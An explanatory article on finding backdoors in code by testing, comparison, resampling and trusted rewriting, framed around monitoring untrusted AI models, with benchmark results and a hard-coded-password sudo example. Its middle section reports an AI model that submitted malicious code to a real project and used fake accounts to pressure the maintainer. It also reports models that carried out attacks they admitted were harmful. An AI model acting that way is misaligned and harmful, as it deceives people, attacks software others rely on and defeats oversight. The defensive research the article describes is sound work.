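# Finding Hidden Backdoors in Code by Testing, Comparing, Resampling and Rewriting It

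## What is a hidden backdoor, and how can code be questioned instead of only read?

A backdoor in a program is a deliberately hidden function that gives someone undue access, or makes the program misbehave, when a secret input or condition triggers it. Otherwise the program works normally. Attackers have slipped backdoors into widely used open-source software, and some home router makers have shipped devices containing them. The usual defence is to read the code, but this takes an expert a long time, and *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) observes that it often isn't done at all.

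Besides reading code, a reviewer can run it and try to trigger a backdoor, run it alongside a version they trust, ask its author to write it again, or have someone else rewrite it. The last two make more sense when an AI model wrote the code, because a model will write the same function five times but a human programmer probably won't.

### Backdoors and bugs

In 2011 attackers tampered with the official download of vsFTPd, a program that serves files over a network. Anyone who then logged in with a username containing the characters ":)" got a root shell, which is a command line with full control of the machine. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, split a backdoor like this into four parts, all of which it needs to work. The input source is where the secret arrives, here the network connection. The trigger is the condition that activates the backdoor, here the test for ":)" in the username.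 The payload is what the backdoor then does, here opening the shell. The privileged state is the attacker's resulting ability to do things the program should have refused.

A trigger can depend on the system clock rather than on something a person types, so that the backdoor opens only during certain hours. In XZ Utils, a compression library that attackers compromised in 2024, the trigger included a cryptographic signature check that only the holder of a private key could pass. Thomas and Francillon, however, describe most documented backdoors as simplistic, with triggers that depend on fixed data such as a password written into the code.

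Their definition covers access to privileged functions or information. It helps to use "backdoor" slightly more broadly, because a payload can also do damage without giving anyone access. The test backdoors that Kokkonis and colleagues assembled include a sound library that encrypts the user's home directory when it reads a secret value in a sound file, and a database program that deletes the directory when it receives a secret keyword.

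A backdoor differs from a bug in being intentional. Thomas and Francillon distinguish between what the developer meant to build, what the program really does, and what the user expects. A backdoor is at least partly present in both the program the developer meant to build and the real one, but the user does not expect it. An accidental vulnerability is present only in the real program.

In practice, nobody can tell a developer's intent from the code alone. A programmer can deliberately plant an ordinary-looking bug (a "bugdoor"), exploit it later, and then claim it was an accident. Code that looks like a backdoor can also be harmless. Earlier researchers had reported a hard-coded login in the firmware of a TRENDnet device, but Kokkonis and colleagues left it out of their test set after concluding that it was a harmless workaround for users who had set empty credentials. An open-source project's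 version history can help because it records who added which lines and when.

Someone deciding whether to accept a piece of code often doesn't need to know whether a flaw was deliberate, because a line that lets strangers in has to be removed either way. But intent affects how hard the flaw is to find. Accidental bugs occur without regard to the tests, so the tests will run into some of them, while someone planting a backdoor can read the tests first and choose a trigger that none of them will activate.

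### Ten lines of sudo

On Linux and similar systems, the command *sudo* lets a permitted user run a command as somebody else, usually as root, the all-powerful administrator account. Before it does so it asks for a password. To show what a backdoor looks like, Kokkonis and colleagues took the function of about ten lines that checks the password and added a hard-coded one. Without its C syntax, the altered function works like this:

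```
verify_user(password):
    result = outcome of the real password check
    if password is "let_me_in":
        result = success
    return result
```

The real check still runs, and the function uses its result for every password except `let_me_in`. For that password, the function discards the result and reports success for any user. This backdoor has all of Thomas and Francillon's parts: the password prompt is the input source, the comparison with `let_me_in` is the trigger, overwriting the result is the payload, and a command running as root is the privileged state.

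A sensible tester would check that the function admits an entitled user with the right password, rejects the same user with a wrong password, and refuses a user without permission. The backdoored function passes all three tests, as the clean one does. Adding more wrong passwords barely helps, because only one of the roughly 630 quadrillion strings of nine keyboard characters triggers the backdoor. A tool that records which lines the tests execute would mark one line as never run. That is a useful hint, but large programs contain many lines that tests never reach, most of them for handling rare errors.

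Fuzzing gets further. A fuzzer is a program that generates many test inputs by mutating earlier ones and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Modern fuzzers can break a long comparison, such as a check for `let_me_in`, into single characters, so that guessing the "l" counts as progress and the fuzzer goes on to the "e". With 256 possible values for each of the nine characters, this takes at most 2,304 guesses in principle, so a fuzzer can find the string fairly quickly.

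In the standard set-up, a fuzzer that tries the secret password reports nothing, because fuzzers normally report crashes and memory errors, and sudo runs the command and exits normally. Catching the backdoor requires a suitable test oracle, the rule that decides whether a program's behaviour on an input is right or wrong. A rule that the program must not crash produces no failures, but a rule that it must refuse every password except the stored one produces one failure on the same run, which is enough to reveal the backdoor.

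Many open-source projects run automated tests on each proposed change, and some add fuzzing, typically for ten minutes. Google's free fuzzing service had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2023. But according to *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026), the existing checks cannot detect a change that adds hard-coded credentials.

The correct rule for sudo fits in one sentence, but for most programs nobody has written the rule down. Much of the work on finding backdoors is therefore getting a substitute for it.

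### Judging a check

A monitor is a person, an AI model or a tool that inspects code before a project accepts it. Suppose a monitor inspects twenty versions of the password function, ten with a hidden password and ten clean. It flags seven of the bad ones, so its recall, the share of backdoored programs that it catches, is 70%. It also flags one of the clean ones, so its false alarm rate, the share of clean programs that it flags, is 10%. Judging a monitor requires both figures, because a monitor that flagged all twenty versions would have perfect recall but be useless. When backdoors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low.

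The monitor's false alarm on the clean version adds to the usefulness cost, which is everything a check takes away from the work: money, delay, reviewers' time, rejected good code and lost functions. The sudo example shows how much the demand on reviewers can differ between tools. Stringer, an older tool that searches a program for fixed strings likely to belong to a trigger, gave an expert 137 strings to check and still missed the hidden password. ROSA, the fuzzing tool that Kokkonis and colleagues built, found it in all ten of their runs, after about eight minutes on average, and left one suspicious input, with each input taking them around two minutes to examine. These results cover a single planted backdoor, so they are weak evidence about recall in general, but they show that a check that takes more of a reviewer's time doesn't necessarily catch more.

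### Why the author may now be an AI model

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, AISI (2026) reported that October. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. The model had internet access and the developer's safeguards against hacking were off, conditions that ordinary users do not get, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The code was a dropper, a program that installs malware, rather than a backdoor waiting for a secret trigger, but testing helped identify it. The student who had warned the maintainer about the code began to doubt the warning when two of the model's accounts argued back, according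 to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no damage, and getting a second assessment from an AI model confirmed that it was malicious.

The follow-up to the incident gives some reason not to rely on a model's own answer about whether its code is safe, even though asking would be simpler. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replays, six of seven models frequently went ahead with the attack in situations where, when questioned separately, they said it would harm real people. The replays involved attacks on a maintainer, not hidden passwords, but they suggest that a model's answers may be a poor guide to its actions.

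An untrusted model is one that might deliberately put a backdoor in the code it writes. A trusted model, often a weaker one, is one that people assume will not. If an untrusted model wrote the sudo function, all ten lines are under suspicion, including the eight or so that are fine. If a trusted model wrote it, that assumption leaves no lines to search for deliberate sabotage, although the model can still write a bad password check by accident. The assumption that it won't sabotage the code could also turn out to be wrong.

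### Four things to do with the sudo function

Four ways to check code beyond reading it come from research on overseeing untrusted models. Much of the best evidence about them comes from conventional software security, where people, not models, planted the backdoors. Suppose that an untrusted model delivered the ten lines above.

One way to question code is to have a model study a function and produce an input that triggers the suspected backdoor. For sudo, the model must propose a specific password that lets in someone who should be refused, such as `let_me_in`. Someone then enters that password into a running copy of sudo, and if the command runs as root, this confirms the backdoor. An input that exposes a backdoor in this way is called a witness input. The technique requires a place to run the code, which for sudo means a sandbox with user accounts and known passwords. However, it makes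 a mistaken accusation easy to dismiss, because sudo refuses the proposed password.

**Differential testing** runs the code and a trusted version that should behave alike on the same inputs, then investigates any difference. Sudo can be compared with sudo-rs, which Arch Linux's *SUDO(8)* manual page describes as a re-implementation with an emphasis on safety. The software company Ferrous Systems has described a test suite that can be switched between the two programs by changing one setting. Given the input `let_me_in`, the backdoored sudo would grant access and sudo-rs would refuse.

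Comparing the two programs exposes the backdoor only if somebody enters the secret password, so the backdoored program could pass the same ordinary tests as the other one. Versions without a backdoor also differ. Ubuntu's *sudo-rs*, a reference page for users of that Linux system, lists among the differences a changed password prompt that breaks scripts waiting for the old wording. A monitor that treated every difference as a backdoor would raise a false alarm over the prompt. Most programs have no independently written equivalent, so the comparison may have to use an earlier version of the same program.

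**Resampling** means asking the same untrusted model for the same function again, say five more times, and comparing the answers. If the model plants the password only occasionally, most of the new versions will return the real check's answer unchanged, and a version with an extra comparison will stand out. This requires no trusted version, only more samples and a way to tell suspicious differences from stylistic ones. But if the model puts `let_me_in` in all six versions, comparing them won't reveal the backdoor.

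**A trusted model can rewrite the function**, working from the original code or from a description of what it should do. A password check has no legitimate need for `let_me_in`, so a good rewrite leaves it out, even if nobody noticed it was there. The trusted model must be capable enough to write the code, which is easy for ten lines but much harder for the whole of sudo. It may also copy the odd comparison because it looks like a feature, or drop something that users relied on.

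## How many backdoors does a reviewer find by reading alone?

Nobody knows what share of real backdoors human reviewers catch, because the ones they miss aren't counted. The known cases aren't encouraging. Backdoored versions of the file servers vsFTPd and ProFTPD circulated for several days, Kokkonis and colleagues report. In 2021 someone spotted malicious changes to the programming language PHP before they reached a release. But the XZ Utils backdoor was discovered because of odd performance problems, and might have lasted much longer if it had run faster.

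To measure recall, researchers have to plant backdoors themselves and count how many a reviewer finds. Quesma, a Warsaw company that tests AI models, did this in February 2026 with a benchmark called BinaryAudit.

### Backdoors in compiled programs

To build BinaryAudit, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, 2026) started with four open-source network programs: the web server lighttpd, the remote-login server Dropbear, the load balancer Sozu, and dnsmasq, which assigns addresses to devices on a network. They added backdoors by hand and compiled the programs into machine code. Compilation discards most of the names and structure that make source code readable.

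Each AI agent received a compiled program and tools for analyzing it, mainly Radare2 and Ghidra. Ghidra, from the US National Security Agency, translates machine code back into rough C. In most tasks the agent had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor, so correctly guessing that a backdoor existed earned no credit. In a few, it received three programs and had to pick out the altered ones. Judging by the task names, 19 of the 33 tasks contain a backdoor, eight use clean programs, and six only test whether the agent can operate the tools.

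In one lighttpd task, the planted function looked for an undocumented header in each web request, ran the header's text as a command and sent back the output. Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes. The model first searched the program for words such as "shell" and "backdoor", without success. It then listed the system functions that the program's 26 libraries used and saw that one library called `popen`, which runs shell commands. The call came from a function named `li_check_debug_header`, which made it more suspicious. The model decompiled and read the function, then checked that the server used it.

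Grabowski and colleagues did not try hard to hide these backdoors, and they think a skilled human could spot them relatively easily. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, still found only 49%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 37%. The later results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* cover 26 models, and none of them beats 49%. These three come closest to the top on detection and false alarms together (cost and time are averages over all 33 tasks):

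| Model | Backdoors found | Clean programs flagged | Cost per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | about 25% | $4.29 | 45 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% | $0.69 | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest effort | 46% | 0% | $1.49 | 29 minutes |

Grabowski and colleagues also reported a false alarm rate of 28%, pooled across all the models they tested. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the task-by-task results in Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*, where most of the errors on clean programs involve Dropbear.

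A false alarm rate of 17% is too high for practical use. Suppose a company scans 10,000 programs, of which ten contain a backdoor. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates, it would find about five of the ten and raise about 1,700 false alarms. Grabowski and colleagues want a practical malware detector to have a false alarm rate below 0.001%. GPT-5.2-Codex raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but that result comes from only about 24 runs. A model with a true false alarm rate of 10% would also raise none in that many runs about one time in twelve.

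A reviewer can also get a low false alarm rate by not looking very hard. In Quesma's *lighttpd-backdoor-detect-negative2*, GPT-5.4 at its default setting spent about a minute on one clean copy of lighttpd and cleared it every time. The same model found only 2% of the backdoors. Effort matters a lot, since GPT-5.2-Codex found 9% at its default setting and 46% at its highest.

The three models in the table missed different backdoors, and together they found 16 of the 19 at least once. The hardest group was in Dropbear, where the tasks involve a broken login check. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh* and *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview* both show zero on all three Dropbear backdoors. Claude Opus 4.6 usually found two of them and never the third. A tampered login check doesn't need to call anything as conspicuous as `popen`, and Grabowski and colleagues note that models struggle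 when a backdoor mimics a legitimate way in. The hidden password in sudo is one such backdoor.

### How far the 49% carries

With only 19 backdoors, finding one more or one fewer changes a model's score by about five percentage points, so the order of the top three means little. The benchmark is also harder than ordinary code review in some ways and easier in others. Machine code is much harder to read than source code, which suggests that the same models would do better on a normal code change. The agents had only free tools, and Grabowski and colleagues had to leave out programs written in Go because those tools could not handle them. But the backdoors were crude, and the four programs are public. DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* warns that a model may recognise a program whose source code it has already read, in which case its score partly measures memory. To avoid this, SRE-Bench uses 19 private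 programs that experts spent over 5,000 hours writing.

The models are also out of date. The newest in Quesma's table is GPT-5.4, which found 18% even at its highest effort setting. Developers have released much stronger models since. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (November 2026) reported that the security company Intezer had used AI agents to rebuild the source code of a real backdoor, TinyTurla-NG, from the compiled file. GPT-5.6 made the engineering decisions. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines, and when Intezer compiled them, a comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions. An agent that can do this can probably read machine code far better than the models in Quesma's table. But Intezer's agents were working on a file already known to be malicious, which is easier than having to decide whether anything is wrong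 with an apparently normal web server. The 49% is best read as a figure for early 2026, and today's is probably higher.

### Planted flaws in source code

There is less evidence for source code. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, planted 11 backdoors in a Python program of about 500 lines and had a small model, Gemma 4 e4b, review it. Winninger specified the backdoors by hand and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them. None of them broke the program's ordinary tests. The reviewer read one function at a time and made several passes, each with a narrow question, such as whether the code matched its description or had undeclared side effects.

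Reading this way, the small model caught six of the 11 backdoors and raised no false alarms. It missed all three that broke a rule applying to the whole program. Winninger then added a small tool that let the reviewer look up the documentation of other parts of the program, and made a stricter version of the code, with precise data types and the program's rules written next to the functions they governed. Either change alone raised the number caught to nine, and both together raised it to ten. The stricter code also led to some false alarms. Without the lookup tool, about one flag in nine was wrong.

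Winninger calls the experiment preliminary, which seems right, because the program is artificial and the scoring rules were made alongside the backdoors. An earlier version that used one general question instead of several narrow ones reversed the result, with the reviewer catching five of eight backdoors in the plain code and four of eight with both improvements. Still, a weak model caught more than half of the backdoors in plain source code, and what it missed depended heavily on whether it could see the relevant rule.

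OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports a much higher figure. Aardvark, an AI agent that looks for security flaws, found 92% of the vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories. But that set mixed known vulnerabilities with planted ones, so the 92% doesn't measure recall for backdoors that someone has tried to hide.

### The 2024 critic study and its successors

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticize code written by another model. Contractors rated sample criticisms, a scoring model learned to predict the ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write criticisms that the scoring model rated highly.

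Most of the training code contained bugs that contractors had planted in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI asked the contractors to test each bug on an existing AI critic and keep it only if the critic missed it at least once in three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. These were ordinary bugs with no secret trigger, but the study still resembles the backdoor problem because a careful saboteur would also test a flaw on the reviewer before submitting it.

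Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code with planted bugs, typically spending about fifty minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the bugs, even though only the contractors could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries and to some bugs being very hard. They also say better human reviewers surely exist, so the comparison is with typical paid reviewers, not experts.

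The models also reported nonexistent problems much more often than the humans did. This was hard to avoid because a longer list of problems was more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. Having contractors edit CriticGPT's reviews helped somewhat. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems.

CriticGPT saw only short snippets of code and was never suitable for everyday use, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). The team built its successor at OpenAI, giving GPT-5 access to the whole codebase and letting it run code. GPT-5 then caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. The team do not report the effects of the two additions separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from running code and how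 much from seeing the whole codebase. By October 2025 the new reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI.

Two choices by Trębacz and colleagues matter for backdoors. First, they gave up some recall to keep false alarms low, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. That makes sense for everyday bugs, but a missed backdoor may do far more harm than a false alarm that wastes half an hour. Second, the reviewer is the same underlying model that writes the code, so if that model were untrusted, it would be reviewing its own code. To look for signs of this problem, they compare how code authors respond to the reviewer's comments. Authors changed their code after 46% of comments on changes written entirely by the model, against 53% for changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the two similar enough to be reassuring. But this comparison measures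 how useful the comments are, and it would not reveal a backdoor that the reviewer let through.

### Not noticing, and explaining away

Reading can fail in two ways, and BinaryAudit has examples of both. The simpler one is not noticing the backdoor. A program may have thousands of functions, and Grabowski and colleagues saw agents decompile them more or less at random, or use up their context windows on harmless libraries.

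The other failure was on a dnsmasq task. Grabowski and colleagues added seven lines to the code that handles requests from devices joining the network. If a request contains option 224, a field they made up, dnsmasq runs the field's contents as a shell command. Claude Opus 4.6 found the text `/bin/sh` in the program, traced it to the right function and saw the call that starts a shell. It then concluded that this was probably dnsmasq's normal feature for running a script when it assigns an address, and moved on. It never checked where the command came from, so it missed that the command comes from a packet sent by another machine. On what appears to be the same task, the model succeeded in two runs out of three.

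Suspicious code often has a plausible innocent explanation, and sometimes someone supplies one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes experiments by Shahriar and colleagues, who added information such as the author's identity or an earlier "safe" verdict to functions under review. The added information swayed all eight models they tested. It mainly changed how readily the models flagged code, with little effect on how well they told bad code from good. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) suggests that a long-time contributor's name might suppress detection, while a newcomer's might improve it. People can be influenced in the same way, as the student in the Mythos 5 incident found.

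Running the code can catch the second kind of failure. For example, someone could test the innocent explanation for dnsmasq by sending the program a request in which option 224 contains a command to create an empty file. If the file appears, the explanation is wrong.

The same method can also rule out false accusations. Gemini 3 Pro reported that one of the clean servers would execute whatever a user typed after the setting `--max-cache-ttl`. Starting the program once with a command there would have shown that it accepts only a number. Adding more readers is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some had been assigned to argue against the finding. A single practical test refuted it. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes Aardvark's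 successor as combining a model's reasoning with automated validation, and reports that false or unimportant findings on one set of code fell by 84% over the trial.

Running the code helps much less with the first failure, when the reviewer doesn't notice the suspicious code. A tester who hasn't noticed the seven lines in dnsmasq has no reason to send option 224, and would have to search for the trigger among all possible requests. Even when a reviewer suspects the right function, a run that shows nothing unusual is little evidence that the function is safe, because the reviewer may have tried the wrong input, like a wrong guess at sudo's hidden password.

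## Can a model produce the input that sets off the backdoor?

A model can often produce the input if the code contains everything needed to work out the trigger. For example, a model that notices a password written into sudo can enter it. If the trigger depends on a secret kept outside the program, as in XZ Utils, the model can't work it out by reading the code. Most of the evidence is about cases between these two, and it comes from ordinary security flaws, whose triggers nobody tried to hide.

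### From a suspicion to a witness input

The dnsmasq backdoor illustrates the procedure well because its seven lines contain the whole trigger. The model first reads the code that handles network requests and names the branch it suspects, which checks for option 224. It then works out what a request needs to reach that branch. Dnsmasq must accept the request as valid, the added lines must be on the path for that type of request, and the request must include option 224 with some text inside. The model writes such a request, using the harmless command that creates an empty file.

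Before anything runs, the model should also write down what the specification requires. A server that assigns addresses may answer the request or ignore it, but a new file should not appear in either case. Without a written prediction, the model could easily see a shell start and decide that starting shells must be a feature. Claude Opus 4.6 made roughly this mistake when it only read the code.

Then somebody sends the request to a sandboxed copy of dnsmasq. If the file appears, the model has produced a witness input, which security researchers call a proof of concept. If not, the model revises the request based on how far it got.

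Program analysis can make the revising much less haphazard. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes PAGENT, a system that helps the model in two ways. Before the first attempt, a conventional analysis tool traces a chain of function calls from the program's entry point to the suspected line. After each failed attempt, another tool reports which functions, lines and branches the input reached. In one case, the flaw was in code that translates TIC30 processor instructions into readable text, but inputs could end up in the code for another processor, the TIC4X. The coverage report showed that the flawed function had never run, so the agent corrected the value that selects the processor and triggered the flaw.

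A working input can also go unnoticed. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. One flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so entrants that ran each input once discarded inputs that worked. Another, an integer overflow, showed up only under a particular error detector, and only one of the seven teams caught it. Such detectors would miss a hidden password, because it causes no error.

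### What a working input proves

Anyone can check a witness input by running the code on it. A judge who would never have noticed option 224 can still send the request and look for the file. The check works even if an untrusted model supplied the input, because the model's motives don't affect the result.

This only works if the judge actually checks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested how much a weak judge gains from a stronger critic. One model answered a problem and defended its answer. A second copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only the defence. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check.

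The critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges no longer accepting wrong answers. A single statement from the critic worked as well as a longer exchange. On code alone, the critic helped in only one of three pairings, and that gain fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge had a simpler prompt.

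The team's essay *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives two examples that show what made the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree with a given number of points and a given total, but it failed to reject some impossible totals. The judge accepted the program at first, until the critic supplied a failing case with three points and a total of three. The smallest possible total for three points is five. The judge worked through the case and changed its verdict.

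In the other example, the critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer when its input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks, invented a special case for zero that the code didn't contain, and rejected the objection. In that pairing, 82% of the judge's correct verdicts were based on real checking when it worked without a critic, but only 31% were when it had one.

The judge traced the program by reasoning about it. Running the program with an input of zero would have printed 4 and ended the dispute. So a monitor that receives a proposed witness input should execute the program on that input rather than rely on a judge to trace it carefully. The study involved ordinary mistakes and only five pairings, so it doesn't show how well a critic would do against sabotage.

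A failed search is much weaker evidence. The model may have looked at the wrong function, or it may not be good enough at constructing inputs. An untrusted model may also have found the trigger without reporting it. A monitor can therefore use an untrusted model's reports of a backdoor, but it should give almost no weight to the model's failure to find one.

Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge had the same problem. The organizers sent them 13 warnings about possible flaws, eight genuine and five false, and asked them to judge each one. Three teams mainly waited until they had an input that caused a crash matching the warning. Zhang and colleagues explain that this method could confirm genuine warnings but could not rule out false ones. Two of these teams made no errors, although one of them answered only once. The third wrongly matched its inputs to two of the false warnings. Two other teams,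 which relied mainly on a model's assessment, could judge every warning and got ten and nine of the 13 right.

### Guessing the trigger or reading it

Suppose the trigger is one of N equally likely values and a tester tries q different ones. Each value has a 1/N chance of being the trigger, so the tester has a q/N chance of finding it. For a 32-bit number, N is about 4.3 billion, so a million tests have about a 0.02% chance of finding the trigger. An even chance would take about 2.1 billion tests, or 25 days at a thousand tests a second.

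Kokkonis and colleagues give an example of such a check, which compares part of the input with the constant `0xdeadbeef`. A model that reads this line of code needs only one test to pass it. The table shows how quickly blind guessing becomes impractical as the secret gets longer.

| Secret | Possible values | Chance that a million blind tests find it |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit number | 65,536 | Certain |
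| 32-bit number | About 4.3 billion | About 0.02% |
| Nine keyboard characters | About 630 quadrillion | About 1 in 630 billion |
| 128-bit key | About 3.4 × 10^38 | About 1 in 3.4 × 10^32 |

The formula assumes that a wrong guess reveals nothing except that it was wrong. A fuzzer that can tell when it has the first character right does far better.

An attacker can make the trigger harder to work out from the code by having the program scramble the input before the comparison. Two of the flaws that the AI Cyber Challenge planted in curl, a tool for transferring data, did this, one with simple bit operations and the other with encryption. Neither plain fuzzing nor any of the seven teams triggered them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models getting the calculations wrong and suggest giving them tools to check the results. The problem seems fixable, because a model can write a short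 script to do the arithmetic. If the program contains the encryption key, the script can use it to work out the input.

A one-way hash is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the backdoored sudo contained only a hash of the secret password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. The model could not work out the password from the hash. It would have to guess passwords, hash each one and compare, so the odds would be q/N again. Guessing would soon find a common word, but not a long random password.

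### XZ Utils and triggers that need a private key

The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 was even harder to trigger, because it accepted only commands signed with the attacker's private key. In a digital signature scheme, a private key is used to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The backdoor contained only the public key, so even someone who understood all of its code could not have signed a command that it would accept.

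A tester can't realistically find the input by guessing. Trying a billion values a second since the Big Bang would have given about one chance in a trillion of hitting a particular 128-bit value. No model, however capable, can produce a witness input for a backdoor like this unless someone breaks the signature scheme.

A monitor can still flag the check as suspicious even if it can't produce an input that passes it. A compression library has no obvious reason to test signatures against a built-in key, and the author should have to explain why it does. But the monitor has to find the check first, and the XZ Utils attackers hid their code in files that looked like test data.

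The monitor can also flag code that no test reaches. A large existing program has many such lines, but a fifty-line change may have few enough that the monitor can ask the author for a test that reaches each one, and refuse any line that lacks a test. An honest author can usually write these tests, but the author of a backdoor would have to show how it works in order to write one that reaches it.

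Attackers can get around this rule if the tool counts only whole lines. The sudo backdoor could fit on a single line that grants access if the real check succeeds *or* the password is `let_me_in`. Every ordinary login attempt would run that line, so the tool would have to record each condition separately to show that the second had never been true.

The monitor can also change the program instead of the input. In a sandboxed copy, it could replace the attacker's public key with one of its own, sign a harmless command and see whether the command runs. This reveals the payload but doesn't produce a witness input for the original program. The method needs care because forcing a check to succeed also makes legitimate code look malicious. For example, any password function lets strangers in if a tester overrides its answer.

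Finally, the monitor can remove suspicious code without proof. Zhang and colleagues report that three of the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge could attempt a repair without first triggering the flaw. Because these repairs could break something, the systems limited their number and held them back until later in each task. Deleting an unexplained signature check from a compression library seems less likely to break something than most such repairs.

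### When the agent gets a hint

The largest set of results comes from *CyberGym*, a benchmark that Wang, Shi and colleagues built from 1,507 real flaws that Google's fuzzing service had found in 188 software projects. An agent gets the code from just before each flaw was repaired and must write an input that crashes that code but not the repaired version. It can run its attempts and use the feedback to improve them.

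The benchmark has four levels, which differ only in how much information the agent gets, according to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026). At Level 0, the agent gets only the code. At Level 1, which the public ranking uses, it also gets a written description of the flaw. The security company depthfirst reports in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the best Level 1 score rose from about 20% when the benchmark appeared in June 2025 to 83.1% in April 2026, achieved by Anthropic's Mythos. Several companies have since claimed more than 90%.

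depthfirst argues that Level 1 is no longer informative at the top, because some of the remaining failures come from descriptions that don't match the flaw or from quirks of the test set-up. That sounds right. For a reviewer with a good description of a suspected memory error, producing the input is now close to routine.

PAGENT gets a more precise hint, the exact line where the flaw occurs, but no description. Desai and colleagues tested it on 203 of the CyberGym flaws. Using DeepSeek-V3.2, a cheap open model, it produced a crashing input for 130 of them, or 64%. An agent using GPT-5 did so for 56, even though it had both a description and the list of function calls from a known crash. Without the coverage reports and other feedback from each run, PAGENT's successes with DeepSeek-V3.2 fell by about 42%. More than half of the 203 flaws come from one project, GNU Binutils, so the exact figures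 may not hold for other software.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on backdoors. PAGENT's analysis tool has rules for 12 kinds of flaw, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or dividing by zero, and a hidden password fits none of them. CyberGym can also treat any crash as wrong, whereas recognizing a backdoor requires someone to specify what the program should have done. The coverage reports would still be useful because they show whether an input has reached the suspected branch, whatever that branch does.

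### When the agent has to find the flaw

A monitor usually has no description of the backdoor and doesn't know whether there is one. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) comes closer to this situation. In its 60 input-writing tasks, the agent gets the source code and the compiled program but no description of the flaw. On November 5, 2026, the leading model, listed as Wonder, scored 80% overall. That score also covers repair tasks, in which the agent already has an input that triggers the flaw. If the two kinds of task count equally, Wonder must have produced working inputs for at least 61% of the flaws, even if every repair succeeded.

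Agents in this benchmark know that there is something to find. Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the latest code of 431 projects, where it had no such assurance. GPT-5 triggered 56 crashes, which led to 22 confirmed flaws that nobody had reported before. Its recall can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many flaws it missed.

In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) had agents find a flaw, write an input that proves it exists, and then repair it. The agents were good at repairs but struggled to find flaws and write the inputs. The size of the programs may partly explain this, since the median project has about 613,000 lines of code and the median crashing input is only 523 bytes.

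Thoroughness may help more than ingenuity. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes tests of whether models could find an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a network administration program. One autonomous agent ran for almost 12 hours, used 60 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), and missed the flaw. A local model that went through the code file by file used 120 million tokens and found it every time.

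#### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge is closer to the backdoor problem because people planted most of the flaws on purpose. DARPA, the US defence research agency, organized the August 2025 final and reports its results in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Of the 63 planted flaws, the seven systems together found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). The share found in the semifinal a year earlier was 37%. A project using only one of the systems should expect less than these combined results.

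Ordinary fuzzing can produce many of these inputs. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer on the flawed parts of each program for up to six hours and found 34 of the 63 flaws. The contest systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to the language models. In 15 of those 22 cases, the system could see the code change that introduced the flaw. Fewer than half of the planted flaws came with such a change, so seeing it seems to have helped. A monitor that reviews an untrusted model's code one change at a time has the same advantage.

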